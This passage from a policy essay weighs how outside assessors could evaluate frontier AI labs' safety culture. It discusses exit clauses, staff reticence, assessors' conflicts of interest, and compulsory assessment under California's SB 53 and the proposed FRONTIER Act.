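Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a lab block publication of the findings but not hide the assessment's existence, purpose or dates. This might persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but the lab would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were worst. The clause might be worth accepting for a first assessment if the public body still received the full report. Readers could then treat a blocked report as a warning.

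Staff may hold back too, even if the assessor keeps their testimony private, because they know a finding may become public later and could reduce the value of their shares. Larkfield's assessor could work from a few hints because the lab kept a log. If a team is afraid of its manager, there may be no log to check, and an assessor using layered disclosure could miss what staff would have said in a confidential assessment.

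Staff mobility helps here, since an assessor can interview people who have left. Former staff have less to fear from their old managers, although some will have grievances and others may have signed confidentiality agreements. An assessor would want to hear similar accounts from current staff before relying on theirs.

A third objection is that the public summary will end up too mild. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

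Assessors may find such pressure hard to resist, because the field is small and people often move between labs and the organizations that scrutinize them. By the time the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, one of the report's writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives labs' incident reports. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor who might one day work for a lab, or sell it a company, has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though none of this shows that anybody softened a finding.

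Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors have rules that make people rotate between assignments or wait before joining a company they examined. AI assessors could adopt similar rules, though these would shrink an already small pool of experts. Charnock et al. also suggest that assessors' colleagues who work outside the lab review the findings periodically.

The public body would be a stronger check, because it could compare the summary with the full report. It would notice if a serious finding had become a remark about room for improvement, or if a qualification had disappeared, as one did from Anthropic's August risk report. But it would need staff who understand AI labs and are willing to embarrass one. It would also need legal protection against requests for the full report, and US law would probably provide that protection.

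### If assessment becomes compulsory

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation probably would not be enough for frontier models on its own, but that it could help build what formal regulation would need. Some of that regulation now exists. *Trust but Verify* says that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises the bill for creating a market for independent verification and expects that market to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

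If the law required culture assessments, labs could not refuse them, so there would be no need to offer an exit clause to persuade labs to take part. The assessor could then publish more, and sooner. The first public report could include findings about hundreds of people, such as the share who would hesitate to delay a release. Common grades would also be more useful, because every lab would answer the same questions on the same schedule.

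A lab could still look for a lenient assessor if the law let it choose one. *Who Can Say No?* mentions an option listed by a UN panel, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise. Licensing would keep out the worst supervisors, but labs could still look for a lenient one among the rest. A safer design would have a public body assign an assessor to each lab and pay the assessor from a common fund.

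The law can force a company to hand over documents, but it can't make an engineer describe a frightening manager. Compulsory assessments could even make people more guarded if the findings led to penalties. Some Dutch bankers were guarded because they feared for their jobs. The assessor should therefore keep testimony private even when assessments are compulsory, and a separate agency should impose any penalties. INPO and the NRC divide the work in roughly this way in the US nuclear power industry.

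If that agency could also stop a lab from training or releasing models, it could force repairs without publication, so the case for publication would be weaker. FINMA's experience with Credit Suisse is still a reason to keep at least the public summary. If people know that a lab has missed its deadline, they can ask the agency why it hasn't acted.
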